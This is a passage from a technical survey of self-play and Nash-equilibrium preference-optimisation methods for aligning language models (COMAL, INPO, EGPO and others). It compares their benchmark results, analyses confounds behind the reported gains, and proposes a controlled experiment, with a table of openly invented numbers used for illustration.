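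| COMAL's win rate against | best checkpoints | final checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| starting model | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| DPO, one pass | 70.6% | 67.8% |
| IPO, one pass | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| iterative IPO | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| INPO, stronger penalty | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| INPO, weaker penalty | 51.3% | 56.8% |

COMAL beat the best INPO model in 413 of 805 comparisons (51.3%), and a fair coin would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. Its margins over DPO and IPO are far larger than sampling error. But the DPO and IPO models were trained with one pass over the prompts, using only answers from the starting model, while COMAL had up to seven passes with newly generated answers. Iterative IPO, which has no last-iterate guarantee, also beat the DPO model, 62% of the time.

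COMAL's advantage is clearer at the final checkpoints than at the best ones. Both INPO runs began to decline after five passes through the data, while COMAL kept improving until the sixth. Against the starting model, INPO's win rate fell from 73.7% at its best checkpoint to 68.6% at the end with the weaker penalty, and from 77.0% to 70.4% with the stronger one. COMAL's stayed at 74.5%, although its win rates against the DPO and IPO models fell by about 3 points. Iterative IPO improved fastest at first and then fell behind as its answers rapidly grew longer. Its results against the starting, DPO and IPO models are identical in the best and final comparisons, so both comparisons probably used the same checkpoint.

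In theory, INPO should approach its regularised equilibrium and stay there, so the decline is unexpected. Over-optimisation against a flawed judge does not explain it, because the training judge also did the scoring and an exploit would have raised the score. Liu and colleagues suspect that INPO had converged or overfitted. Overfitting to the 60,000 training prompts would be consistent with the decline, as would accumulated error from inexact minimisation. Cycling would instead make later models lose to earlier ones and then recover. Testing for it would require comparing each checkpoint with the run's own earlier checkpoints, but the published curves show the average win rate against a fixed group of models.

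COMAL's advantage could also come from the new reference, the smaller step size, or both. Up to round 12, COMAL was the same run as INPO with the weaker penalty. Liu and colleagues then changed the reference and cut the step size fivefold at the same time, and they did not try the smaller step with the old reference. They also chose round 12 for the change after seeing INPO's win rate level off between rounds 12 and 24, so COMAL benefited from information about the test prompts that was not used for INPO.

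### Larger models, and a judge that cannot cycle

The version published at ICLR 2026 uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B instead. Liu and colleagues trained both for 18 rounds, or three passes through the data, and COMAL replaced its reference policy after each pass. The judge used in training again scored responses to the same 805 test prompts. The comparison used COMAL's final checkpoint and the best checkpoint from each of the main INPO and iterative IPO runs.

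| COMAL's win rate against | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DPO, one pass | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| IPO, one pass | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| INPO, best checkpoint | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| iterative IPO, best checkpoint | 60.2% | 56.9% |
| INPO, small steps, final checkpoint | 86.1% | – |
| iterative IPO, small steps, final checkpoint | 63.0% | – |

These margins are too large to come from sampling error. Treated as a tournament, the results imply a duality gap in the training game of at least 0.28 for the INPO model on Llama and at least 0.20 for iterative IPO. No model in the group beat COMAL, though none was trained specifically to do so. The results again do not show that last-iterate convergence explains COMAL's lead over DPO, because iterative IPO beat the same DPO models nearly as often as COMAL did, 78.6% of the time on Llama and 76.7% on Qwen.

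On Llama, INPO and iterative IPO both got rapidly worse from round 7, even though only INPO has a last-iterate theorem. Round 7 is also the first to reuse prompts, but the same reuse did no harm on Qwen. Liu and colleagues think the cause is that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through extensive preference training, which leaves less room for further updates. They had to raise $1/\eta$ from 0.002 to about 0.1 to keep the two baselines stable, and the resulting models were weaker.

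COMAL used both penalty strengths, 0.002 for its first six rounds and 0.1 for the remaining twelve, so its steps became fifty times smaller at the point where the baselines broke down. Liu and colleagues credit the changing penalty strength for COMAL's stability. However, they did not run iterative IPO on the same schedule as a control, so it's unclear how much of the Llama result comes from the moving reference and how much from the step-size schedule.

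The comparison on Qwen2.5-7B is cleaner because every method kept the same step size throughout. Iterative IPO replaces its reference every round, INPO never does, and COMAL did so every six rounds. Iterative IPO and INPO tied, and COMAL beat each of them about 57% of the time, roughly four standard errors above 50%. This is the best evidence so far that occasionally changing the reference helps a language model.

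It is unlikely to have helped by preventing cycles, because the judge in these experiments cannot produce any. To imitate annotators who disagree, Liu and colleagues averaged the predictions of two Bradley-Terry reward models, $r_1$ and $r_2$, with equal weight. Let $a$ be the lead of answer $y$ over $y'$ under $r_1$, and $b$ its lead under $r_2$. The judge prefers $y$ when

$$\tfrac12\sigma(a)+\tfrac12\sigma(b)>\tfrac12 \iff \sigma(a)>1-\sigma(b)=\sigma(-b) \iff a+b>0.$$

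So the judge always favours the answer with the higher total score $r_1+r_2$. A ranking by total score has no cycles, and on every prompt the top-scoring answer beats all the others, apart from exact ties. Liu and colleagues are right that no single Bradley-Terry model reproduces the mixture, but one can reproduce its order of the answers, though not its win probabilities. In this game the last policy of plain MWU also converges if the steps are small enough, so exact iterative IPO would not need modifying to converge. Unequal weights or a third reward model would have allowed cycles.

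The judge in the 2024 experiment compares two answers directly, so its preferences may well cycle on some prompts. This makes the experiment the better test of the theory, and in it the best checkpoints of COMAL and INPO were indistinguishable.

### The same models under GPT-4

Liu and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard in the normal way, with GPT-4 as the judge and a fixed opponent.

| model | AlpacaEval, Llama | Arena-Hard, Llama | AlpacaEval, Qwen | Arena-Hard, Qwen |
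|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 25.0 | 21.3 | 14.7 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 48.6 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 54.3 |
| INPO | 51.6 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 62.2 |
| iterative IPO | 50.6 | 43.8 | 42.9 | 64.5 |
| COMAL | 53.5 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 63.0 |

Iterative IPO scores higher than COMAL in three of the four columns. No gap between the two exceeds 3 points, or about one standard error of a difference, so the result is best read as a tie. COMAL's advantage under the training judge, where its win rates over iterative IPO were 60% and 57%, does not appear in these results.

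Liu and colleagues offer two reasons. Iterative IPO was evaluated at its best checkpoint and COMAL at its last, and COMAL doesn't optimise against a fixed opponent. Both points are fair, and their data support the second. Even under the training judge, iterative IPO beat the starting Llama model more often than COMAL did, 94.2% against 90.4%, but lost to COMAL head to head. A weak opponent doesn't separate strong models well. The change of judge also matters, and a head-to-head comparison under GPT-4 would have distinguished the two effects.

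The iterative methods kept more of the starting model's other abilities than single-pass training did. On Llama, DPO and IPO lost 13 to 15 points on BBH and about 14 on HumanEval, a coding test. COMAL lost 3 points on BBH and 2 on HumanEval, and iterative IPO lost 4 and 1.5. On school mathematics, COMAL finished half a point above the starting model and iterative IPO finished 5.5 points below it. All the mathematics scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. With a sample that size, the 6-point gap between the two methods is 12 answers.

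### Look-ahead updates

EGPO, the extragradient method, has one language-model experiment. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B-it on Alpaca, then trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts for ten epochs. A second Gemma-2-2B-it, trained on a mixture of public preference datasets, supplied the preferences. Zhou and colleagues treated this model as the ground truth, not as an estimate of human opinion, so it also judged the results. For each method, they kept the two checkpoints that won most often against the starting model, then compared these checkpoints in pairs.

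| method | win rate against the starting model | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9–77.4% | – |
| MPO | 70.2–71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Nash-MD | 72.8–72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| regularised MWU | 71.8–72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| online IPO | 66.3–66.8% | 64.8–66.2% |
| Nash-MD, policy-gradient version | 55.1–55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |

EGPO came first in every pairing, but its lead over MPO is small. EGPO's win rates in the four pairings of their checkpoints were 50.6%, 52.1%, 52.8% and 53.1%, and changing the MPO checkpoint shifted the result by up to 2 points. The lead over regularised MWU is more reliable and more interesting, because the two methods differ in theory only by the look-ahead. However, each EGPO update takes two gradient steps, which Zhou and colleagues list among the method's limitations.

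The largest difference in the experiment was between two implementations of one method, Nash-MD, so it had little to do with the algorithms' convergence guarantees. One implementation used the single-step loss that Zhou and colleagues derived, and the other used the policy-gradient form from a public library. The first beat the second about 70% of the time, a bigger margin than EGPO had over Nash-MD, MPO or regularised MWU.

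Zhou and colleagues also report that their preference model behaves non-transitively, because MPO beat Nash-MD head to head but had a slightly lower win rate against the starting model. This breaks strong stochastic transitivity by about a point, but it isn't a cycle. The pairings give a strict order, in which each model beats all those listed after it: EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, regularised MWU, online IPO, policy-gradient Nash-MD and the starting model. Averages over many prompts can hide cycles on single prompts, so the game may still have had some, but the experiment has no visible cycle for a last-iterate method to fix.

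Nash-MD is the only method whose final checkpoint was included in the pairwise comparisons. EGPO's two best checkpoints came from epochs 5 and 8 of 10. Picking the best checkpoint is sensible, but the theorem bounds the duality gap of the last iterate. Zhou and colleagues measured the duality gap only in simulated games, with both tabular policies and neural networks. With exact updates of tabular policies, EGPO's gap fell in a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

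Zhou and colleagues left ONPO, the optimistic method of Zhang and colleagues, out of this comparison, along with SPPO, because it targets the original game and not the regularised one. Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several standard benchmarks, but these measure the quality of the final model, not its distance from equilibrium. Liu and colleagues describe how to run OMWU, the same update as ONPO, with existing preference losses, but leave the large-scale test to future work.

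### Other penalties and more players

Tang and colleagues tested RSPO, which adds a penalty to the SPPO loss, on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Their best setting, a mixture of forward and reverse KL, raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from SPPO's 28.5% to 35.4%. The gain is about three standard errors, but it is the best result from a study of more than 120 fine-tuned models, and the best of many scores on one benchmark tends to be partly luck. The convergence theorem can cover this mixture if the step size is small enough for the weight on reverse KL, because forward KL is convex and reverse KL supplies the curvature the proof needs. Forward KL alone tended to shorten answers, while reverse KL raised the raw win rate. Length control favours short answers that still win, so the mixture's higher score may be due as much to the scoring rule as to the equilibrium.

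*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), also published at ICLR, trains each policy against a population of opponents instead of one, with a penalty for deviating from the reference policy. It extends the duality gap to games with many players, but its evidence on language models again comes from instruction-following benchmarks, where its reported scores are higher than those of the two-player methods.

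### What each study measured

No study in this group measured the duality gap of a language model. One could estimate a lower bound on it by freezing the final model, training a new opponent to beat it under the same judge, and recording that opponent's win rate. The tournaments provide such an estimate only incidentally, because their opponents were trained for other purposes.

| study | models and length of run | what it measured on language models | did the training judge also score the results? |
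|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2B, 3 rounds; Llama-3-8B, 4 rounds | quality after each round (gap only in a small poker game) | no: cost model, GPT-4o, standard benchmarks |
| COMAL 2024, Liu and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B, up to 42 rounds | long run, best and final checkpoints (gap only in the three-answer game) | yes |
| COMAL 2026, Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, 18 rounds | win rate over the run (gap only in the three-answer game) | yes, with GPT-4 as a secondary judge |
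| EGPO, Zhou and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B-it, 10 epochs | quality of the two best checkpoints (gap only in simulated games) | yes |
| ONPO, Zhang and colleagues | – | quality only | no |
| RSPO, Tang and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | quality only | no |
| *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* | – | quality only | no |

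## Separating the effect of the theory from the other causes of improvement

None of the language-model experiments measured a duality gap, so the claim that convergence guarantees produce better models is based on benchmark scores. But a self-play run usually differs from its DPO baseline in several ways, and most of those differences can raise a score without moving the policy towards an equilibrium.

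### What else can raise the score

| what changes along with the method | how it can raise the score | control |
|---|---|---|
| fresh answers from the current model | The judge compares answers that the model would give now, so training corrects its present mistakes. | Draw the baseline's answers from the current model too. |
| best against worst of $K$ samples | Pairs have wider margins, so each comparison gives a clearer signal. | Use the same $K$ and the same selection in every run. |
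| a better preference model | The labels contain fewer errors. | Train every method with one judge. |
| the loss and the effective step size | The loss sets how strongly each pair pushes the model and how soon the push fades. | Search step sizes for each loss and compare at equal drift. |
| tuning effort | More trials find better settings, and the best of many scores is partly luck. | Give each method equally many trials and choose on separate prompts. |
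| more prompts and compute | The model gets more corrections on more topics. | Equalise judged pairs and gradient steps. |
| longer answers | GPT-4 judges favour them. | Compare answers of similar length. |
| the training judge's taste | The model learns quirks that the training judge shares with the test judge. | Test with a judge from a different family. |
| a moving reference | Each replacement lets the model drift further from where it started. | Add a run with a fixed reference and a weaker penalty. |

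Most of the other causes of improvement appear in the published comparisons. COMAL made up to seven passes over the prompts, while its DPO baseline made one. DNO trained on a stronger model's answers. SPPO's lead over IPO probably comes from one extra term in the loss.

A moving reference is the easiest of these to confuse with convergence. Suppose the judge gives every answer a fixed score $r(y)$. Solving the penalised problem $n$ times, with each solution as the next reference, gives

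$$\pi_n(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,n\,r(y)/\tau},$$

which is also the solution of a single problem with penalty $\tau/n$. Under such a judge, moving the reference only weakens the penalty. The same holds in a preference game with two answers, because the difference between their win rates doesn't depend on the opponent.

The two schedules differ in the three-answer game, but the moving reference does better only after many replacements. With $\tau=0.5$, in the linear approximation near the equilibrium, $n$ replacements divide the KL to the equilibrium by about $1.175^n$, while one game with penalty $\tau/n$ divides it by about $1+0.175\,n^2$. The moving reference therefore gets closer to the equilibrium from about the 33rd replacement. Before then it still needs less computation, because a game with a very weak penalty takes many more steps to solve. But an ablation that only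 freezes the reference, as in the MPO experiments, can't show whether an improvement comes from convergence or from letting the policy move further from the original reference.

Longer answers can also account for a large part of a gain. Chen, Zhu and colleagues proposed S-SPPO, a variant of SPPO. On Llama-3-8B, its raw AlpacaEval win rate is 6.7 points above SPPO's with GPT-4 as the judge and 5.4 points above with GPT-4 Turbo. With length control, those leads fall to 2.2 and 2.7 points. S-SPPO's answers were 160 to 220 characters longer on average.

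### Fresh answers with the loss held fixed

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, came close to isolating the effect of fresh answers. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons and relabelled the dataset with it, treating its labels as the truth. An offline run trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss. An online run used the same loss but sampled answers from the policy during training and labelled them with a smaller preference model, trained on the same relabelled pairs. Both runs therefore started from the same preference labels. The large model scored both policies against a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts.

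They compared the policies at equal KL from the starting model. As the KL grew, win rates first rose and then fell, as usually happens when a policy starts to exploit an imperfect training signal. At a given KL the online policy generally won more often, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on two. If anything, the design favoured the offline policies, because they were tuned over learning rates, penalties and training lengths, while the online run used a single configuration.

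Feeding the online run's saved answers to an offline run in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected. Shuffling them at random removed most of the online run's advantage on three of the four datasets, although light shuffling did no harm. So the content of the answers matters less than whether the model trains on them while they still resemble what it would currently produce. Self-play methods that sample once per round rely on the same tolerance for slightly stale data.

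Training on better answers did little to help either. An offline run on pairs written by the online run's strong final policy improved only slightly on the starting model. Offline policies became better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones in the dataset, with 60 to 70% accuracy, but they wrote worse answers than the online policies, whose accuracy stayed around or below 50%.

By equation (2), a policy at the regularised equilibrium has raised each answer's probability in line with its win rate, so its log-ratios to the reference should rank its own answers roughly as the judge does. Tang, Guo and colleagues found that none of their policies, including the online ones, did this significantly better than chance, and they conclude that all of them were probably far from optimal. The test is demanding, because a policy's own answers may be nearly tied, but the result suggests that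 online training won more often without getting close to the equilibrium that the theorems describe.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why offline training goes wrong that does not involve a game, since it assumes that preferences come from scores. DPO penalises leaving the reference only through the answers in the dataset. Suppose the reference policy gives only two of three possible answers, and DPO with $\beta=0.1$ learns implied scores for those two that are both too low by 0.01. Each then has $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of its correct probability, and the remaining 10% goes to the third answer. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Shusheng Xu and colleagues, 2024), in which tuned PPO beat DPO in every test, contains a more extreme example, in which a policy that minimises the DPO loss gives an answer that the reference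 never gives 90% of the time, while PPO never gives it. RLHF avoids the problem because it samples from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to those samples.

This led Song and colleagues to HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to the DPO loss. The fresh samples have no preference labels, so the experiment separates the stabilising effect of online data from the effect of new labels. Compared with DPO on Reddit summarisation, with three seeds, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and lowered the KL from the reference from 45 to 27 nats. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the KL fell from 69 to 49 nats. The win-rate gain on the smaller model is only about two standard errors. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO scored 30.7% on length-controlled AlpacaEval against DPO's 28.4%,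 a difference of about one standard error.

Training on fresh answers helps more on some tasks than on others. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) built synthetic tasks in which the reward depends only on the length of the answer. In the hard tasks, the best length was one that the starting model rarely produced, and in the easy task it was the typical length. They varied how stale the training samples were by changing how many the trainer drew before updating. On the hard tasks, fresher samples gave faster and better learning under PPO and two other algorithms, and DPO on fresh answers did best. On the easy task, freshness made little difference, and DPO on fresh answers tied with the other methods. Tajwar and colleagues expect most real data to resemble the hard tasks, because people's preference labels usually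 favour longer answers than models give.

The exploration problem Nan and colleagues prove for INPO doesn't depend on cycles either. They credit Xie and colleagues (2025) with showing that iterative DPO can need exponentially many samples even when Bradley-Terry holds. So a method that finds rare good answers would also beat its rivals under a judge with fixed scores.

### Samplers, tuning and implementation

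Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO loss and changed only where the two answers in each pair came from. Their analysis starts from the shape of the sigmoid. When two answers have very different scores, the sigmoid is nearly flat, so a gradient step barely corrects an error in the gap between them. The remedy is to draw each pair in inverse proportion to the slope at its score difference $t$:

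$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(t)} = 2 + e^{t} + e^{-t}.$$

The constant term corresponds to sampling pairs uniformly. The exponentials correspond to sampling one answer from a distribution tilted towards high scores and the other from one tilted towards low scores. With uniform pairs alone, the error in every score difference after $T$ exact steps is at most $0.588^T$. With a mixture of both kinds of pairs, it is at most $0.5^{2^T-1}$, because the error roughly squares at each step. After five steps the bounds are 0.07 and $5\times10^{-10}$.

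Training on the best and worst of $K$ samples approximates the tilted part of this mixture. This selection, which Wu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use, can therefore speed up plain DPO in a setting with no cycles.

In practice the scores are unknown, so Shi, Zhou and Du built the tilted distributions by mixing the current model's token scores with the reference model's. They trained for three rounds, with three seeds from the second round on. Their judge was a scalar reward model, which can't produce cyclic preferences. The table gives win rates against the reference model on test prompts, with standard deviations for the last round.

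| where the two answers come from | Safe-RLHF, round 2 | round 3 | Iterative-Prompt, round 2 | round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both from the reference model | 70.4 | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 71.2 | 79.0 ± 0.9 |
| both from the current model | 71.0 | 78.3 ± 0.2 | 77.5 | 83.5 ± 0.9 |
| one from each | 70.2 | 78.7 ± 0.2 | 80.3 | 82.1 ± 1.3 |
| mixture of uniform and tilted pairs | 71.9 | 80.7 ± 0.8 | 77.7 | 84.4 ± 1.7 |

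Sampling from the current model had added 4.5 to 5 points by the third round. The better sampler added 2.4 points on one dataset and 0.9 on the other, but only the 2.4-point gain is well outside the variation between seeds. The judge used in training also scored the results, so the gains may not carry over to other judges. Shi, Zhou and Du say that scores from a reward model are not enough.

Even choosing better offline examples can produce a gain as large as those in the self-play papers. In *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), auxiliary networks pick 32 of every 64 examples for DPO to train on. The method beat the best competing offline method by 0.4 to 6.3 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, depending on the setting. SPPO's lead over the DPO run in its own paper was 6.2 points.

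PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, also benefits from fresh answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods using the same base models and exactly the same preference data, with at most 60,908 examples. PPO beat DPO on every dataset. On average it led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, 2.9 on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. PPO learns a scalar reward model, which assumes that preferences contain no cycles, so none of this lead can come from handling cycles. Beating DPO by 3 points on AlpacaEval therefore doesn't show that a self-play method is better than competent ordinary RLHF.

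Results also vary with implementation. The two versions of Nash-MD performed differently on language models, and they also differed in the simulated games of Zhou and colleagues, where the policy-gradient version converged only when the KL penalty was large, even with exact updates. The result of a comparison between Nash-MD and another method therefore depends partly on which version of Nash-MD the experimenter used.

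### What only the convergence theory predicts

If a last-iterate method does better than plain self-play because its final policy settles instead of circling, its lead should be confined to prompts whose best answers form a cycle. To test this, one can pool answers from several models for each prompt, have the judge compare every pair, and mark the prompts on which no answer beats all the others. With eight answers, this takes 28 comparisons per prompt. Based on the results of Tajwar and colleagues, the gains from fresh data should instead be largest on prompts where the starting model rarely gives the best answer, whether or not the preferences cycle. The two groups of prompts may overlap, so an analysis should label each prompt both for cycles and for how often the starting model gives the best answer.

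The lead should also grow with the number of rounds, because the last policy of exact MWU moves away from the equilibrium while the other method approaches it. But growth alone is weak evidence for the theory. In Shi, Zhou and Du's experiment, the advantage of sampling from the current model on Safe-RLHF grew from 0.6 points in round 2 to 5.0 in round 3, even though the judge's preferences couldn't cycle. A falling duality gap doesn't distinguish the methods either, because when one answer beats all the others, any method that learns to prefer it lowers the gap.

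Oscillation leaves a more specific trace. Suppose exact MWU circles the equilibrium once every $N$ rounds. Near the equilibrium, the current policy's win rate against its own version from $k$ rounds earlier is approximately

$$P(\pi^t\succ\pi^{t-k}) \approx \tfrac12 + A\,\sin\!\Big(360^\circ\cdot\frac{k}{N}\Big).$$

A cycling policy beats its recent versions, ties with the one from half a cycle ago and loses to those between half a cycle and a full cycle old. In the three-answer game, at the distance from which Liu and colleagues start their runs, $A$ is about 0.05. With $\eta=1$ and a 30-step cycle, the policy would beat its version from seven or eight steps earlier about 55% of the time and lose to the one from 22 steps earlier equally often. In contrast, an improving policy beats all its earlier versions, and an overfitting policy loses to the best of them and doesn't recover.

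The trace is hard to see for two reasons. First, if only 8.4% of prompts have cycles, the highest rate that Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured for GPT-4-Turbo, the 5 points shrink to 0.4 when averaged over all prompts. Distinguishing that from a tie at two standard errors would take nearly 60,000 comparisons, so the test should use only the prompts with cycles. Second, policies can beat each other in a circle even if the judge ranks all answers consistently, just as dice can beat each other in a circle even though the numbers on their faces have a fixed order. A control run with a judge whose preferences can't cycle shows how much of the pattern arises this way.

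The last prediction is that the mixture of all checkpoints is closer to the equilibrium than the last checkpoint of plain self-play. If somebody trains an opponent against each of them, the opponent trained against the mixture should do worse. The mixture needn't win a direct match, since an equilibrium that uses every answer scores exactly 50% against any policy. If preferences don't cycle and training is still making progress, the last checkpoint should be closer to the equilibrium, because the mixture includes early, weaker models. Testing the mixture requires little more than storing the checkpoints, since one can assign each test prompt to a checkpoint picked at random.

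### An experiment that separates the causes

The predictions suggest a test that compares the same methods under a judge that can cycle and one that can't.

1. Build a judge with a dial for cycles. Take three frozen scoring models, for instance for overall quality, factual detail and tone, and standardise their scores $s$, $u$ and $v$ for each prompt. Define

$$P(y\succ y') = \sigma\Big(s(y)-s(y') + \kappa\,\big[u(y)v(y')-v(y)u(y')\big]\Big).$$

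Swapping the answers flips the sign of everything inside the sigmoid, so the two probabilities sum to one. With $\kappa=0$ this is a Bradley-Terry model, and larger values of $\kappa$ produce cycles. An experimenter can then measure how many prompts have a cycle among their best answers at each setting.

2. Cross the factors. Use the INPO loss and the DPO loss, answers from the starting model and from the current model, $\kappa=0$ and one larger value, and three reference schedules: fixed, replaced every round, and replaced every six rounds. That makes 24 combinations. With the INPO loss and fresh answers, the three schedules are INPO, iterative IPO and COMAL, so one program covers all three methods.

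3. Equalise the inputs. Every run gets the same prompts, the same number of newly judged pairs and the same number of gradient steps. Pairs are two independent draws, without best-of-$K$ selection, because selection changes the update that the theory describes.

4. Equalise tuning. Search the same number of settings for each combination, say eight, and pick the best on validation prompts that appear nowhere else.

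5. Train each combination with at least five seeds, for as many rounds as the budget allows, and save every checkpoint.

6. Compare at equal drift. Record the KL from the starting model throughout and compare checkpoints at the same few KL levels, as Tang, Guo and colleagues did. Report results separately for pairs of answers whose lengths differ by less than 10%.

7. Score the policies with two judges. The constructed judge defines the game, so the duality gap refers to it. A held-out judge from another model family, unconnected to $s$, $u$ and $v$, measures whether the answers got better in a sense that users might care about.

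8. Estimate the duality gap. Freeze the final policy and train an opponent by reinforcement learning, rewarding each of its answers with the probability that the constructed judge prefers it to an answer from the frozen policy. Start several opponents from different models, choose the strongest on validation prompts and measure its win rate $w$ on new ones. The gap is at least $2(w-\tfrac12)$. Repeat this for the mixture of checkpoints.

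Testing all 24 combinations with five seeds each takes 120 runs, not counting tuning. If each run takes as long as the 2024 COMAL run, which took nearly nine days on eight GPUs, the total is about 8,600 GPU-days. The central comparison, between iterative IPO and COMAL on fresh answers, needs only 20 runs with two judges and five seeds. That is about 1,400 GPU-days, and a smaller model would reduce it further.

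### Reading the results

The table shows four of the combinations, all with the INPO loss. Its numbers are invented to illustrate how to read the results. "Quality" is the win rate against the run in the first row under the held-out judge, at equal KL. "Opponent" is the win rate of the strongest trained opponent under the constructed judge.

| answers and reference | quality, no cycles | opponent, no cycles | quality, cycles | opponent, cycles |
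|---|---|---|---|---|
| from the starting model, fixed | 50% | 68% | 50% | 70% |
| fresh, fixed (INPO) | 62% | 56% | 61% | 63% |
| fresh, replaced every round (iterative IPO) | 63% | 55% | 61% | 66% |
| fresh, replaced every six rounds (COMAL) | 63% | 55% | 63% | 57% |

Fresh answers raise quality by 12 points under the judge without cycles and by 11 under the judge with them. The gain is nearly the same under both, so it must come from the data rather than from handling cycles.

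The theory's own effect is the difference between iterative IPO and COMAL, and how that difference changes when the judge's preferences contain cycles. Without cycles, the best opponent beats both methods 55% of the time. With cycles, it beats iterative IPO 66% of the time and COMAL 57%, which gives estimated duality gaps of 0.32 and 0.14. The difference in win rates therefore grows from 0 to 9 points, as last-iterate theory predicts.

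To see whether 9 points could be noise, suppose that retraining with a new seed changes each figure by a standard deviation of 2 points, which is within the range of 0.2 to 2.5 points that Song and colleagues and Shi, Zhou and Du report for their win rates. With five seeds, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.3 points. The difference between two such differences has a standard error of 1.8 points, so 9 points is five standard errors. COMAL's quality advantage under the cyclic judge is 2 points, about one and a half standard errors, and could be zero.

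In this invented case, occasionally changing the reference makes the model harder to beat at the game, but nearly all the gain in quality comes from fresh answers. If instead COMAL's opponents did equally badly without cycles, the schedule would be helping in some other way, perhaps through a better effective step size. If the two methods tied under both judges, the run was probably too short, or the steps too small, for iterative IPO to start cycling.

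### Limits of the design

We can use a constructed judge to test what happens if preferences cycle in a particular way, but not to measure how often people's preferences cycle. An experiment with many cycles could confirm the theory, yet we could still learn little from it about a deployed assistant. Running several values of $\kappa$ helps, because readers can then look up the advantage at whatever cycle rate later turns out to be realistic.

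The trained opponent gives only a lower bound on the gap. If the opponent does poorly, the policy may be strong, or the opponent's training may have failed. Researchers should therefore first check that the same procedure finds the flaw in a policy with a known weakness, such as one that always gives the same answer to a cyclic prompt. Even then, reinforcement learning won't find an opponent whose answers it never samples. Nan and colleagues prove that INPO has the same problem.

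Matching the KL is also debatable. If a method is good because it lets the model move a long way safely, comparing it with others at equal KL hides part of its advantage. It is better to report the whole curve of win rate against KL, and a method that keeps improving at a KL where the others get worse deserves credit. Equal tuning budgets have a similar flaw. Eight trials cover much less of COMAL's range, because COMAL has a step size, a penalty and a schedule to set, while iterative IPO has only a step size.

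Finally, results from a 1.5-billion-parameter model may not hold for a large one. Tang, Guo and colleagues found that the gap between online and offline training narrowed, but did not close, as they scaled the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The effects of the other causes may also change with scale.

### Theory as a source of algorithms

A guarantee that doesn't cover a training run may still have led to the right algorithm. Song and colleagues' coverage analysis assumes bounded rewards and accurate learning on the data, neither of which is certain in practice, but it led them to the missing KL penalty, and adding the penalty helped. Shi, Zhou and Du prove their rates for policies stored as tables, but the sampler they derived still did best with language models on both datasets. The derivation of DPO assumes Bradley-Terry and exact minimisation, but the method works well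 enough that developers use it where neither holds.

Derivations help in practice because they fix the form of a loss and leave few arbitrary choices, so a researcher tests a handful of candidates instead of hundreds. They also specify what a correct implementation should compute. Zhou and colleagues checked which update a gradient step performs, and this led them to the single-step loss that improved Nash-MD.

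One weakness in the case for theory is that papers seldom report the derivations that led nowhere, so the successes overstate how reliable theory is as a guide. Heuristics also do well, as SimPO's lead over SPPO on AlpacaEval suggests. Theoretical predictions are also sometimes wrong. According to the standard analysis of IPO, the optimal offline policy improves on the policy that generated the data, but when Tang, Guo and colleagues trained on answers from a strong policy, the result was far weaker than that policy. They suspect that the analysis fails because it assumes the data cover every possible answer. Finally, the useful part of a derived loss can be one that the theorem doesn't cover, which is probably true of the extra term in SPPO.
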